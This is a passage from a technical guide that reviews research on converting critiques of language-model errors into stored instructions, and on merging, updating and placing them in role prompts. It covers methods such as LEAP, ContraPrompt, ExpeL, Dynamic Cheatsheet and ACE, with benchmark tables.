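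The largest gain in the table is 7.5 points, on DROP. On the mathematics benchmarks GSM8K and MATH, no model gained more than about 1 point, and some lost a little. Neither level of generality was consistently better, and Zhang and colleagues recommend trying both on validation questions.

They looked into two of the failures. Gemini Pro's principles for HotpotQA were correct, but they were wordy, repetitive and too close to the examples they came from, and condensing them recovered only part of the loss. This is a milder form of the "Answer $48" problem. Llama-2-70B wrote useful principles but didn't follow them, and it didn't follow GPT-4's either, so a better reflector wouldn't help it.

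The worked examples seem to have kept some models' scores from falling further. When Zhang and colleagues removed the examples and kept the principles, Gemini Pro's score on HotpotQA fell from 19.8% to about 3%, perhaps because the prompt no longer showed what a finished answer should look like. GPT-4's score rose from 27.8% to 31.2% with the same change. Many role prompts contain instructions but no examples, so developers should test them in that form.

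LEAP's headline result on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of 27 varied reasoning tasks, looks better than it is. At least one of LEAP's two lists beat the baseline in 37 of 42 combinations of task and model, but these cover only the 14 tasks that the researchers selected because the differences there were more meaningful. On the other 13 tasks, reported in the appendix, at least one list beat the baseline in only 10 of 39 combinations, and both did worse than the baseline in 17. Counting a success whenever either list wins also favours the method, since a developer has to choose one before seeing the test results.

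The appendix also counts the individual answers that the principles fixed and spoiled. On a task about the order of events in a person's day, they fixed 31 and spoiled 10. On a task about humorous misspellings of names, they fixed 14 and spoiled 38.

### Comparing a failure with a success

A reflector that sees only a failed attempt has to infer what would have succeeded. *ContraPrompt* (Rishav, Pujari and Rastogi, 2026) lets the model try each training question up to three times, with brief feedback after a failure. If a retry succeeds, a stronger model reads the reasoning from both attempts and writes what the better one did differently as a rule in the form "When [input pattern], [strategy] because [causal justification]". Training-Free GRPO also compares several attempts at one question.

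Suppose the generator first answers the price question with 50 dollars because "the changes cancel", and on the retry writes "after the cut: 40 dollars; 20% of 40 is 8; final price: 48 dollars". The critique already contains the point about 40 dollars. Comparing the two answers adds a habit that worked, writing down the amount after each change. Several of ContraPrompt's rules describe similar habits. One is to name the paragraph that supports each fact before combining facts, and another is to update a written list after every swap when objects change places.

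Claude Haiku 4.5 answered the questions, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the rules. The main comparison was with GEPA, a prompt-improvement method by Agrawal and colleagues that learns from one attempt at a time.

| Benchmark | Test questions | Original prompt | GEPA | ContraPrompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 200 | 25.0 | 39.8 | 48.1 |
| GPQA Diamond | 98 | 63.3 | 67.4 | 74.5 |
| Big-Bench Hard | 540 | 26.1 | 87.6 | 88.3 |
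| GDPR-Bench (privacy violations in code) | 687 | 10.1 | 12.2 | 14.4 |

ContraPrompt came first on all four benchmarks, but it beat GEPA by only seven answers on GPQA and four on Big-Bench Hard. Its jump from 26% to 88% on Big-Bench Hard is too large to be an improvement in reasoning alone. The original prompt probably led to answers in a form that the exact-match scoring rejected. On HotpotQA, some of the published rules are plainly about format, such as leaving out introductory words because the scoring penalises them. Rishav and colleagues acknowledge this and keep such rules as legitimate corrections. A team that wants better reasoning should count them separately.

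An ablation, in which the researchers removed one component at a time, gives better evidence that the comparison itself helps. Without the pairs of attempts, scores averaged 16% lower than with the full system. The drop was the same when the rule writer saw both final answers but not the reasoning behind them. The second result is another reason to store the generator's reasoning with each critique.

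ContraPrompt needs a retry that succeeds, and only 20% to 37% of first failures led to one. For the rest, it groups similar failures and looks for a shared cause. The successful attempt had feedback that the failed attempt lacked, so the difference between them may come partly from that feedback. Rishav and colleagues suggest repeating the experiment with retries that receive no feedback.

### Storing the condition with the instruction

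Two good instructions can contradict each other if they are written without the conditions under which they apply. For example, the 42 test scenarios in Gallego's Memory-as-a-Tool include moral dilemmas that the model must sometimes judge by their consequences and sometimes by fixed duties. Advice to weigh the harms improves an answer based on consequences but spoils one based on duties.

In this system, the model stores its guidelines in text files. Before a task, it lists the file names and opens the files that look relevant. After feedback, it edits an existing file or creates a new one. The model therefore uses the file name to judge whether a guideline applies. The system prompt instructs it to use names such as "research_notes" instead of "research_notes_for_task_123", and to write notes that don't focus on concrete examples. One stored rule also states its condition in its opening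 words, "For visual writing tasks".

Some details of the original tasks still ended up in the instructions. A file on duty-based ethics includes the advice that pressing charges may be a moral duty when someone has broken the law, which looks like a leftover from one dilemma. This advice will do no harm on similar dilemmas, but it is not a general principle.

Gallego ran short sequences of three related tasks with Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro. After two rounds of feedback, answers written with the stored guidelines scored as well as or better than answers that the model had criticised and rewritten on the spot. The answers written with guidelines also cost much less for Claude, the only model whose costs the paper plots. A judge model scored the related tasks by the same hidden marking scheme, so these results are weak evidence about reasoning accuracy.

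Explicit conditions also help when a list of rules grows long. Rishav and colleagues applied ContraPrompt to the task of labeling numbers in company filings with one of 139 accounting tags. The system wrote 79 rules. Fourteen applied everywhere, and the other 65 were divided among 11 topics, such as debt or leases. One rule for debt distinguishes the amount a company has borrowed on a credit line from the maximum it may borrow. Accuracy rose from 67.2% to 74.9%, compared with 73.0% for GEPA. On the four main benchmarks, giving the model all the rules at once, without conditions to select among them, lowered scores by 6% on average.

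### Describing the task instead of the error

*Beyond Output Critique* (Wan, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) starts from the question, whereas all the methods described so far start from a mistake. In its method, Self-Thought, the model answers once and then writes an abstract description of the task that covers the quantities involved, the constraints, the general type of problem and the steps for solving it. The model then answers again with this description in its prompt.

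For the price question, the description might say that a starting amount $A_0$ goes through $n$ percentage changes $p_1, \dots, p_n$ in order, and that the final amount is

$$A_n = A_0 \prod_{i=1}^{n}\left(1 + \frac{p_i}{100}\right)$$

This gives $50 \times 0.8 \times 1.2 = 48$ for the price and $2{,}000 \times 1.1 \times 0.9 = 1{,}980$ for the salary. It also removes the need to find where the generator went wrong, which is the step models do worst.

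With GPT-4o-mini, Self-Thought worked far better than self-criticism. In the Game of 24, where the model has to combine four numbers to make 24, Self-Refine lowered accuracy from 38.8% to 25.5%, while Self-Thought raised it to 87.8%. Across five tasks, Self-Thought raised mean accuracy from 30% to 54%. Reasoning models gained less, with o3-mini rising from 73% to 78% and DeepSeek-R1 from 69% to 72%.

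Self-Thought writes a new description for every question, so it doesn't produce a reusable instruction, but a variant called Distil-Thought does. Wan and colleagues randomly picked one description from the cases that GPT-4o-mini had successfully corrected and gave it to smaller models in addition to their own descriptions. The table has the results for Llama-3.3-70B. Recoveries are wrong first answers that became right, and regressions are right first answers that became wrong, both as a percentage of all questions.

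| Task | First answer | Own description | With the reused description | Recoveries (reused) | Regressions (reused) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 19.4 | 64.3 | 100.0 | 80.6 | 0.0 |
| Word sorting | 75.0 | 98.8 | 100.0 | 25.0 | 0.0 |
| Checkmate in one move | 8.0 | 2.7 | 38.7 | 38.7 | 8.0 |
| AIME 2024 | 33.3 | 36.7 | 46.7 | 20.0 | 6.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 3.3 | 16.7 | 23.3 | 20.0 | 0.0 |

The perfect scores come from tasks in which every question has the same form, so a description of one question nearly explains how to solve them all. AIME problems have much less in common. Each AIME set has only 30 questions, and the reused description produced three more correct answers than the model's own description on one set and two more on the other. In chess, the model got every question wrong that it had originally got right, although it gained many more correct answers than it lost.

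A plain summary of the problem did worse than the structured description on the AIME sets, so the benefit isn't due only to an extra round of thinking. But the model could always see its first answer, so the experiment doesn't show how well the descriptions would work in a prompt that the generator reads before its first attempt.

A task description looks like the better starting point for a product that answers one type of question. Instructions based on errors make more sense when the questions vary but the generator keeps making the same mistake.

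### Lessons compared with the mistakes themselves

All this effort would be unnecessary if a model could learn as much from seeing the mistake next to the correct solution. Alazraki, Mozes and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs can implicitly learn from mistakes in-context*, tested whether written explanations add anything. They put eight example questions in the prompt in one of three forms:

- each question with its correct solution
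- each question with a wrong solution, an explanation of the error, and the correct solution
- each question with the wrong and the correct solution but no explanation.

GPT-4 wrote the explanations. Seven models then solved new problems from four maths datasets, corrected wrong answers and marked answers as right or wrong.

Leaving out the explanations gave better results in 88% of the combinations of model, dataset and task. Accuracy was 1.9 points higher on new problems and 2.2 points higher on corrections. On new problems, the prompts with explanations did about 0.3 points worse than prompts that contained no mistakes. Eight pairs also beat 14 correct solutions of about the same total length in over 80% of cases, so prompt length doesn't account for the benefit of the wrong solutions.

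The models could apparently work out the explanations without seeing samples. Four annotators used a scale from 0 to 2 to rate 300 explanations that the models wrote when marking answers. The average rating was 1.01 when the prompt had contained sample explanations, 0.98 when it had contained only pairs of solutions, and 0.68 when it had contained only correct solutions.

This is a serious objection to storing critiques in their original form, but a weaker one to general instructions, because Alazraki and colleagues didn't test any. Each of their explanations concerned one example. For a problem about calories in boxes of biscuits, the explanation was that the solver should have multiplied by the number of bags. The correct solution below it already showed that step, so the explanation was redundant. A converted instruction adds a condition that specifies which other questions the lesson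 covers.

Zhang and colleagues had already argued that explicit principles are the key to learning from mistakes. As evidence, they reran an earlier method that showed models wrong solutions without principles, and found that it did no better than ordinary examples. But that method made its wrong solutions by shuffling the numbers and equations in correct ones, whereas Alazraki and colleagues used mistakes that models had really made. Their experiment is therefore the better test of whether models learn from mistakes without principles.

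In a side experiment with TRAN, Yang and colleagues changed the labels in a set of tweets so that every tweet with a hashtag counted as offensive. On the tweets with changed labels, the model was right 16.8% of the time. Adding four similar past tweets with their labels to the prompt raised this to 31.9%, and adding TRAN's own rules as well raised it to 38.9%. When the researchers wrote the true rule into the prompt, accuracy exceeded 80%. The model mostly failed to pick up the pattern from the examples. It also failed to write the pattern down correctly, since one of its rules applied only to "controversial" hashtags.

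A written instruction can be much more useful than examples if it is correct and has the right scope, but reflectors often get the scope wrong. The hashtag rule was also arbitrary, and a model may need less help with percentages because they appear often in its training data.

None of these experiments compares general instructions with the raw mistakes they came from, using the same questions and the same model. A developer can easily run that comparison by testing the percentage instruction against a prompt that instead contains the price question with its wrong and correct solutions. If the solutions work just as well, including them may be safer for a handful of errors, because the reflector could make a mistake when converting them into an instruction. For dozens of errors, the solutions would fill much of the prompt, while each instruction takes up a line.

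## Merging instructions without losing or corrupting them

A reflector that reads dozens of critiques will write some instructions several times in different words. The copies take up room in the prompt, and they do more harm in a system that fetches only a few instructions for each question, because near-identical entries can fill every place. *MemX* (2026), which describes a memory system for AI assistants, reports that without de-duplication the top five results of searches for procedures were all variants of one template. But merging can destroy good instructions by combining two that only look alike or by dropping details that mattered.

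### Duplicates, contradictions and lookalikes

Suppose the list already contains "When percentages are applied one after another, compute each on the latest amount", and the reflector proposes three more instructions:

- "Successive percentage changes multiply." This is the stored method in other words, so it is a duplicate.
- "Shares of the same total add." In the café question, the 20% who order tea and the 30% who order coffee make 50%, if nobody orders both. This is a different method for a different kind of question, and it needs its own entry.
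- "When percentages are applied one after another, compute each on the original amount." One changed word turns the stored instruction into its opposite, which gives 50 dollars for the price question. A false critique could easily produce it.

Checking for exact matches takes the least computation. *MemX* trims spaces from the ends of each entry and keeps one copy of any repeated text. This never merges two different instructions, but it misses duplicates that differ by even one word. *MemX* also returns at most one entry for each combination of type and tags. That rule would be a mistake here because these instructions might all have the tag "percentages", and only one would be returned.

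A second check compares embeddings. An embedding is a list of numbers that a model computes from a text, in such a way that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The usual measure of closeness is the cosine of the angle between two embeddings $u$ and $v$:

$$\cos(u,v) = \frac{u \cdot v}{\|u\|\,\|v\|} = \frac{\sum_i u_i v_i}{\sqrt{\sum_i u_i^2}\;\sqrt{\sum_i v_i^2}}$$

A value of 1 means the two lists point in the same direction, and a value near 0 means the texts have little in common. Real embeddings contain hundreds or thousands of numbers, but the table uses invented ones with only two to keep the arithmetic simple. If the stored instruction has the embedding (3, 4) and the instruction about shares has (4, 3), their similarity is (12 + 12) / (5 × 5) = 0.96.

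| New candidate | Illustrative embedding | Illustrative similarity to the stored instruction | Correct treatment |
|---|---|---|---|
| "... compute each on the original amount" | (5, 12) | 0.97 | Contradiction: settle it |
| "Shares of the same total add" | (4, 3) | 0.96 | Keep separately |
| "Successive percentage changes multiply" | (0, 5) | 0.80 | Duplicate: merge |

A system that discards everything above 0.9 would lose the instruction about shares and keep the duplicate. It would also discard the contradictory instruction, but only because the correct one was already in the list. If the false one had come first, the system would have discarded the correct one.

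The numbers are made up, but similarity scores do have this weakness because they reflect topic and wording, while two instructions may differ in only one condition. *RaMem* (2026) measured a related problem in SimpleMem, a memory system that ranked a related memory from the wrong context first in 44% to 54% of examples, depending on the model. Those memories recorded past episodes, so the percentages may not carry over to instructions.

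Silently discarding entries makes such errors hard to find. A system described in *Entity-Collision* (2026) drops any new entry with a similarity above 0.92 to an old one, but logs the event. At first it compared each entry with the memories of all users, so one person's note could disappear because another user had stored something similar. The fix restricted the comparison to entries the user adding the note is allowed to see. Instruction lists need a similar restriction, since an instruction for the generator and a similar one for the critic are not duplicates.

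The third check is to ask a model whether two instructions are the same, contradictory or new, as TRAN did for its if-then rules. A model can consider the conditions, especially if it has to try the instructions out:

```
Stored instruction: [text]
New instruction: [text]

1. Write a question to which both instructions apply.
   If there is none, answer NEW.
2. Solve the question twice, following one instruction each time.
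3. If the results differ, answer CONTRADICTORY.
   If they agree and the new instruction covers no question
   that the stored one misses, answer SAME.
   Otherwise answer NEW.
```

Both solutions of the price question give 48 for the duplicate, while the contradictory candidate gives 50. No question fits both the stored instruction and the one about shares. The earlier candidate, "equal percentage rises and falls do not cancel", would get the label SAME because the stored instruction already covers it. If this narrower instruction had arrived first, the general one would get the label NEW and make the narrower one redundant, so it is worth comparing the instructions in both directions.

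The three checks work well in sequence. Code removes exact copies, embeddings pick out the five or so closest entries, and a model judges only those. A verdict of SAME should add the new critique to the stored instruction's evidence. If the verdict is CONTRADICTORY, the developer should return to the source critiques, where the known answer of 48 resolves the conflict, rather than keep the newer instruction just because it is newer.

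### Adding, editing and voting

After a system determines how a candidate instruction relates to the list, it has to update the list. ExpeL, the 2023 agent that writes insights from its successes and failures, does this one line at a time. Its rule-writing model receives the numbered list with each new set of attempts and chooses from four operations. Each rule has an importance count.

| Operation | When the prompt allows it | Effect on the count |
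|---|---|---|
| ADD | The new rule is very different from the existing ones | Starts at 2 |
| EDIT | A rule is not general enough or could be better | +1 |
| UPVOTE | A rule is strongly relevant to the task | +1 |
| DOWNVOTE | A rule contradicts or duplicates another | −1 |

The system deletes a rule when its count reaches zero. The model can make at most four changes per call and only one to each existing rule. Instead of adding the duplicate "Successive percentage changes multiply", the model could upvote the stored rule, raising its count from 2 to 3. Two downvotes would delete the rule to use the original amount. Zhao and colleagues chose to remove rules gradually because even a successful attempt can produce a bad rule.

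They also tested the rules and the agent's stored examples of past successes separately. On HotpotQA, the success rate was 28% without learning, 31% with examples alone, 36% with rules alone and 39% with both. Examples helped more than rules on the household tasks of ALFWorld, where the success rate was 40% without learning, 55% with examples alone, 50% with rules alone and 59% with both. Rules seem to help more with analysis, and examples with tasks that depend on an exact series of actions.

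The choice of rule writer mattered too. GPT-4's rules produced the 39% score on HotpotQA, while rules from GPT-3.5 or a person produced 32%. When Zhao and colleagues also showed the rule writer the agent's reflections on its failures, the score fell to 29%. They suspect that some reflections contained invented claims, which developers should expect from unchecked critiques.

Over many updates, a rule's importance count can rise while the rule becomes too general to be useful. *Useful Memories Become Faulty When Continuously Updated by LLMs* (Zhang, Lin and colleagues, 2026) tracked the top-rated rule over 200 rounds of ExpeL's method on ALFWorld. The rule began with 28 votes and gave concrete advice for tasks that involve examining one object with another, which was to find both and use the direct interaction between them. By round 80 it had 46 votes and recommended the simplest action with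 the fewest prerequisites. By round 200 it had 99 votes and started with "Prioritize actions that directly advance the current subgoal", which an agent would do anyway.

Each edit had added a vote while keeping the votes for the old wording, so the count of 99 combined votes for three different rules. An edit should therefore create a new entry with its own count unless it changes only the wording and not the meaning.

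### Rewriting the whole list

Some systems have no separate edit operations. In the main version of Dynamic Cheatsheet, a model writes out the entire memory again after every question. Suzgun, Yuksekgonul and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamic Cheatsheet*, describe it in two steps:

$$\tilde{y}_i = \text{Gen}(x_i, M_i) \qquad M_{i+1} = \text{Cur}(M_i, x_i, \tilde{y}_i)$$

The generator answers question $x_i$ with memory $M_i$ in its prompt. A curator, which is the same model with a different role prompt, then reads the memory, the question and the answer $\tilde{y}_i$, and writes the next memory. The curator isn't given the correct answer, so it has to judge whether $\tilde{y}_i$ is worth learning from. The table gives accuracy in percent for this version and three alternatives.

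| Model and task | Plain prompt | Fuller prompt, empty memory | Rewritten memory | All past answers pasted in |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2024 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 50.0 | 26.7 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 23.3 | 36.7 | 6.7 |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2024 | 20.0 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 13.3 |
| GPT-4o, AIME 2025 | 6.7 | 10.0 | 16.7 | 3.3 |
| GPT-4o, Game of 24 | 10.0 | 19.0 | 93.0 | not tested |
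| GPT-4o, engineering questions | 53.2 | 51.6 | 44.0 | not tested |

The fair baseline is the fuller prompt with an empty memory, and against it, memory accounts for half of Claude's gain on AIME 2024 and none of GPT-4o's. GPT-4o made its large gain in the Game of 24 by writing a short Python program early on that tries every combination of the four numbers, then storing and reusing it. Claude did not store such a program and rose only from 12% to 14%. A variant that also retrieved similar past questions raised GPT-4o to 99% on this task.

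Models are better at reading long texts than at writing them, and Suzgun and colleagues noticed that when the curator rewrote the memory, it sometimes replaced part of it with a note such as "Previous content [...] preserved". The next call received only the note, so the replaced content was lost. They suggested storing the entries in a database so that the model wouldn't have to write them all out again.

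*Agentic Context Engineering* documents a more extreme case, from a run of Dynamic Cheatsheet on AppWorld, where an agent writes code to operate simulated apps for email, payments and music. After 60 updates the memory contained 18,282 tokens and the agent's accuracy was 66.7%. The next rewrite reduced the memory to 122 tokens, and accuracy fell to 57.1%, below the 63.7% that the agent scored with no memory at all. The paper calls this sudden loss context collapse. (*RaMem* uses the same term for retrieving memories from the wrong context.)

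This was one run, but Zhang and colleagues saw something similar in a different system. Their memory for household tasks held 50 entries totaling 48,506 characters, and a single update by GPT-5 nano merged them into one entry of 1,960 characters. Three sizes of the Qwen3.5 model then solved 6, 10 and 13 fewer of the 48 test tasks, though all three still did better than without a memory.

A related fault, which *Agentic Context Engineering* calls brevity bias, can develop gradually. Techniques that improve a prompt by repeatedly rewriting it tend to settle on short, general sentences. In one earlier study of generating software tests, the prompts converged on near-identical requests to make sure that methods behave as expected. A list of instructions about percentages might similarly be reduced to "Be careful with percentages".

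### ACE: small edits to numbered entries

ACE, the system in *Agentic Context Engineering*, is meant to prevent both faults. Its playbook consists of separate entries, each with an identifier and two counters:

```
[pct-00012] helpful=3 harmful=1 ::
When percentages are applied one after another,
compute each on the latest amount.
```

An update takes five steps:

1. The generator attempts a task with the playbook in its prompt. In some versions it also lists the identifiers of the entries it used.
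2. The reflector compares the attempt with the result, explains what went wrong and marks those entries as helpful, harmful or neutral. It can refine its analysis over several rounds, usually up to five.
3. The curator reads the reflection and the playbook, and writes only what is missing.
4. Ordinary code gives each addition an identifier, appends it to the right section and updates the counters.
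5. Code compares the entries' embeddings and merges those that are too similar. This can happen after every update or only when the playbook has outgrown its space.

No model rewrites the whole playbook, so a model can't lose an old entry by summarising it. Code can also combine several updates at once. On a set of financial questions, learning took 91.5% less time and cost 83.6% less than with Dynamic Cheatsheet.

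The counters are weaker evidence than they look. "Helpful" is the reflector's opinion, and the reflector can mark an entry helpful on a question that the generator would have answered correctly without it. The published curator prompts also offer only one operation, adding an entry, so the curator can't correct a faulty instruction. It can only add a better one, and the faulty one remains until pruning removes it.

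In the main AppWorld experiment, DeepSeek-V3.1 filled all three roles, so the system was not learning from a stronger model. In the table, "offline" means the system learned from training tasks before the test, and "online" means it learned from each test task after attempting it and before starting the next. The scores average two measures of task completion over a normal and a harder test set.

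| Method | Known answers while learning | AppWorld average |
|---|---|---|
| Agent without learning | – | 42.4 |
| Training examples in the prompt, offline | Yes | 46.0 |
| GEPA, offline | Yes | 46.4 |
| ACE, offline | Yes | 59.4 |
| ACE, offline | No | 57.2 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet, online | No | 51.9 |
| ACE, online | No | 59.5 |

In ACE's ablations, small edits to the playbook contributed more than the other parts tested. On the normal test set, the agent averaged 53.3 without learning, 56.9 when ACE rewrote the whole playbook at each update, and 70.3 with small edits, so small edits account for 13.4 of the 17 points gained. Over both test sets, the average was 55.1 without a separate reflector or repeated passes over the training tasks, 56.8 with the reflector, and 59.4 with both. In the online setting, starting from a playbook learned offline raised the average from 56.1 to 59.5.

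ACE did well on AppWorld without known answers because it could learn from programs that crashed or returned the wrong kind of data. But in FiNER, which requires choosing one of 139 accounting tags for a number, a wrong tag looks just like a right one. The table compares FiNER with Formula, a set of financial calculations.

| Method | FiNER | Formula |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 without learning | 70.7 | 67.5 |
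| ACE offline, with known answers | 78.3 | 85.5 |
| ACE offline, without known answers | 71.1 | 83.0 |
| ACE online, with known answers | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| ACE online, without known answers | 67.3 | 78.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet online, with known answers | 74.2 | 69.5 |
| Dynamic Cheatsheet online, without known answers | 68.3 | 62.5 |

On FiNER, almost all of the 7.6-point gain disappeared when the reflector didn't have the known answers, and learning online without them made the model perform worse than not learning at all. Careful merging can't make up for bad critiques. Formula is an exception, perhaps because a model can recheck a calculation more easily than a choice among 139 labels.

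Occasional bad critiques did much less damage. In another FiNER test, a reflector instructed to write harmful advice replaced the usual one at every fifth update, and accuracy was still 76.1%. Accuracy fell below the starting level, to 66.7%, only when every update was harmful. Using the weaker GPT-OSS-120B as the reflector gave 76.6%. In real use, however, a reflector that misunderstands a topic may repeat the same error, which is harder for good advice to offset than isolated mistakes.

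ACE's accuracy on FiNER varied with the similarity threshold for merging entries. It was 77.0% with a threshold of 50%, 73.9% with 70% and 78.6% with 90%. The paper describes ACE as robust to this setting, and all three results beat the 70.7% scored without learning. But the gap between the best and worst settings was more than half of ACE's gain, and accuracy didn't rise or fall steadily with the threshold, so a developer would have to test several values.

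ACE also improved other models, by varying amounts. When run offline with known answers, it raised GPT-5.1's average on the normal AppWorld tasks from 54.2 to 60.2, and GPT-OSS-120B's average on all AppWorld tasks from 34.6 to 40.5. Llama-3.3-70B gained only 2.4 points on FiNER. On DDXPlus, a medical diagnosis test, DeepSeek-V3.1 rose from 75.2% to 90.2%. According to the paper, some tasks don't need a long playbook, such as the Game of 24, where one good rule may be enough.

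### What hundreds of updates do to a list

These results are less reassuring because a list can get worse as new critiques arrive. Zhang and colleagues tested seven published systems, including ACE and Dynamic Cheatsheet, and each fell from its best score in at least one setting. After 400 updates on AppWorld, ACE was 50 points below its peak with GPT-5.4 mini and 10 below with Claude Sonnet 5. Some drop is normal because a peak score is partly luck, but 50 points is too large a drop to explain that way.

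The researchers built a stream of puzzles based on ARC-AGI, in which the solver works out a rule for changing a grid of coloured cells. Each puzzle combines one of six ways to select objects, such as taking the largest, with one of seven changes, such as recolouring. The researchers gave the memory writer correct solutions to separate the effect of updating from the effect of bad evidence.

They first took 19 puzzles that GPT-5.4 had solved without a memory, and had it write lessons from the solutions to those same puzzles. When it wrote lessons from all the solutions in one pass, accuracy stayed at or near 100%. When it updated the memory after each puzzle, accuracy fell to about 54% after ten rounds. (The paper's abstract gives 54% as the failure rate, but the body and the figure show it as accuracy.)

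That comparison exaggerates the damage, because puzzles chosen for having been solved once will not all be solved again. In ten repeat runs, one-pass updating scored 70.0% and streaming 55.8%. A larger experiment used the 33 puzzles that GPT-5.4 solved in at least half of ten runs without a memory:

| Condition | Average accuracy | Solved at least once in ten runs |
|---|---|---|
| No memory | 58.5 | 33 of 33 |
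| Memory after one epoch | 55.1 | 22 of 33 |
| Memory after ten epochs | 38.5 | 20 of 33 |

An epoch is one pass through the puzzles. The selection of the puzzles may inflate the result in the first row, but it can't explain the fall from 55.1% to 38.5% between the first and tenth epochs. Judging by the last column, the memory must have been leading the model towards wrong solutions, because a model that solves a puzzle about half the time should almost never miss it ten times in a row.

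Stronger models did better but still had the problem. In a further test, a coding agent could freely inspect, revise and delete its own memory, and each model used its maximum reasoning budget. The scores are the percentage of 50 test puzzles solved.

| Model | No memory | Peak | After 400 updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 78 | 80 | 68 |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 40 | 58 | 48 |
| GLM 5.2 | 22 | 44 | 22 |
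| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 28 | 40 | 18 |

Scores peaked early, between updates 32 and 128. By the end, only Claude Sonnet 5 still did better with its memory than without it. Each puzzle is worth two points, so the small differences mean little. Newer models may also manage their memories better.

Long prompts were not the main cause of the lost accuracy, since adding enough unrelated puzzles to bring the prompt to about 790,000 tokens lowered accuracy by less than 4 points. GEPA's search for a better prompt raised the streamed memory's score from 47.9% to 66.3%, but the winning prompt instructed the solver to treat any stored strategy as a tentative hint and ignore it when it conflicted with the examples.

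#### Three causes

Zhang and colleagues trace the faulty entries to three causes, one of which is that the model groups experiences that don't belong together. It sorted the six puzzle types correctly when it could keep the solutions and wait, though it needed 568 examples before its store covered all six. When it had to write a lesson at every step, it regularly combined different types.

Another cause is that a lesson loses the conditions under which it applies. One puzzle required keeping only the largest object. GPT-5.4 solved it in 10 of 10 attempts without a memory but in only 2 of 10 with a stored lesson to keep the objects with the most common shape. The percentage list would lose conditions in the same way if a model merged the instruction about successive changes with the one about shares into "When a question has several percentages, combine them in order". That instruction is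 wrong for the café example, though it sounds reasonable.

The remaining cause is a narrow stream of examples. After repeated updates on one type of puzzle, the solver could still solve the exact puzzles it had seen, but it failed on simple variations. ACE's curator produced similarly specific entries for household tasks, such as one that ends with taking a vase from a desk, which doesn't help when the object is a CD on a shelf.

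Repeated updates can gradually introduce several of these faults. In one run, GPT-5.4 wrote a good starting memory for household tasks, and the much weaker GPT-5 nano then updated it 200 times. The largest Qwen3.5 model solved 41 of 48 tasks with the original memory, 22 with the final one, and 19 with no memory. In the final memory, 21 of the 38 entries began with advice to light up the target with a desk lamp, which matters in only 8 of the 48 tasks. Two entries were identical. The memory had also lost a useful hint that the agent can cool an object at the fridge without putting it inside. An exact-match check would have removed one of the identical entries, and a similarity check might have caught the repeated lamp advice, but neither could have restored the fridge hint.

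#### Which part of an update does the harm

The same stream of puzzles also allowed restrictions on what an update could do. GPT-5.4 had to update the memory after every puzzle, and the table shows its accuracy after 400 updates.

| What the update could do | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| Rewrite existing entries | 43.2 |
| Only add entries, with the old list visible | 50.0 |
| Add and delete entries, but not rewrite them | 64.0 |
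| Only add entries, with the old list hidden | 70.0 |
| Store the correct solutions and write no lessons | 76.6 |

Accuracy without a memory was 38.6%. The paper calls rewriting the most damaging step, but banning it gained 6.8 points, while hiding the old list from the model gained another 20. Earlier mistakes in the list seem to have led the model to write more. With eight puzzles per update, however, hiding the list made the results slightly worse, and the list grew too long to fit in the prompt. The best practical compromise seems to be letting the model see the list, add to it and delete from it, but not rewrite it. This gave 64% accuracy with one puzzle per update and 66% with eight.

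ACE works in much the same way, which supports its design. But the solutions that GPT-5.4 had not turned into lessons outperformed all of the lists, as they did in other environments. In four repeats on ALFWorld, GPT-5.4 mini succeeded in 51.6% of tasks without a memory, 57.1% with Dynamic Cheatsheet, 75.3% with ACE, and 91.1% with the records of past attempts in its prompt. A model had shortened each record but never merged it with another.

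ACE's playbook did better than the records in some cases. On AppWorld, Claude Haiku 4.5 completed 74% of tasks with the playbook and at most 70% with the records. *Agentic Context Engineering* also reports a higher score for the playbook, 59.4 against 46.0 for training examples in the prompt. The two papers used different models and different forms of the records, so neither settles which approach works better.

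Records also have to be correct. When Suzgun and colleagues pasted in all past answers without checking them, GPT-4o's score on AIME 2024 fell from 20.0% to 13.3%. At that accuracy, most of the pasted answers must have been wrong.

### Keeping the list repairable

The safest precaution is to keep the source critiques, with their questions, answers and scores, after writing instructions from them. When a contradiction appears, the critiques show what an instruction was for and can be used to rewrite it. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) describes a memory system that never updates its summaries in place when their format changes. It keeps the lessons and the event log in append-only tables and regenerates everything else from the original work records. The book acknowledges that no comparative evidence shows this works better than gradual rewriting, though the results on one-pass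 updating suggest that it does.

New critiques should be collected until there are enough to compare, and each batch should contain one type of task. On the puzzle stream, accuracy after 400 examples was 43.2% with compulsory updates after every example and 59.0% with updates after every 32. On ALFWorld, writing lessons for each task type separately worked better than mixing the types, and writing them in one pass beat streaming by 17 to 38 points. In the running example, mistakes about successive changes would go in one batch and mistakes about shares of a total in another. The reflector can then identify what the questions in each batch have in common, and has less opportunity to blend the two methods.

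Every edit should also be reversible, which is easy if code makes the changes and keeps the old versions:

| Edit | What to store | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|
| Add | The new entry and the critiques behind it | Switch the entry off |
| Modify | A new version, with new counters if the meaning changed | Switch the old version back on |
| Merge duplicates | Both original entries and their critiques | Restore both |
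| Delete | The entry, marked as inactive, and the reason | Switch it back on |
| Vote | The question and the version that received the vote | Remove the vote |

The code can also reject suspicious updates. A limit on how much the list can shrink in one update, say 20%, would have prevented the drop from 18,282 to 122 tokens. The slow drift of ExpeL's top-rated rule would have passed this check, so catching it requires regularly testing the list against an older version.

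A team with a few hundred critiques may be able to rebuild its instruction list from the stored critiques whenever enough new ones have arrived, instead of updating the existing list. It can do this one task type at a time and keep the previous list until the new one has proved better.

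## Adding instructions to role prompts

A system with a generator, a critic and a reviser has three prompts, and an instruction only has an effect in the prompt of a model that can use it. The developer therefore has to decide which prompts should contain each instruction, and whether to include it for every question.

### Choosing the role

The stored record usually shows which role went wrong. An error of method calls for an instruction to the generator, a missed error for one to the critic, and a good critique badly applied for one to the reviser. In the running example:

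| What the record shows | Role | Instruction |
|---|---|---|
| The generator took the second 20% from 50 dollars | Generator | "When percentages are applied one after another, compute each on the latest amount." |
| The critic approved the answer of 50 dollars | Critic | "When percentages are applied one after another, check that the solution computes each on the latest amount." |
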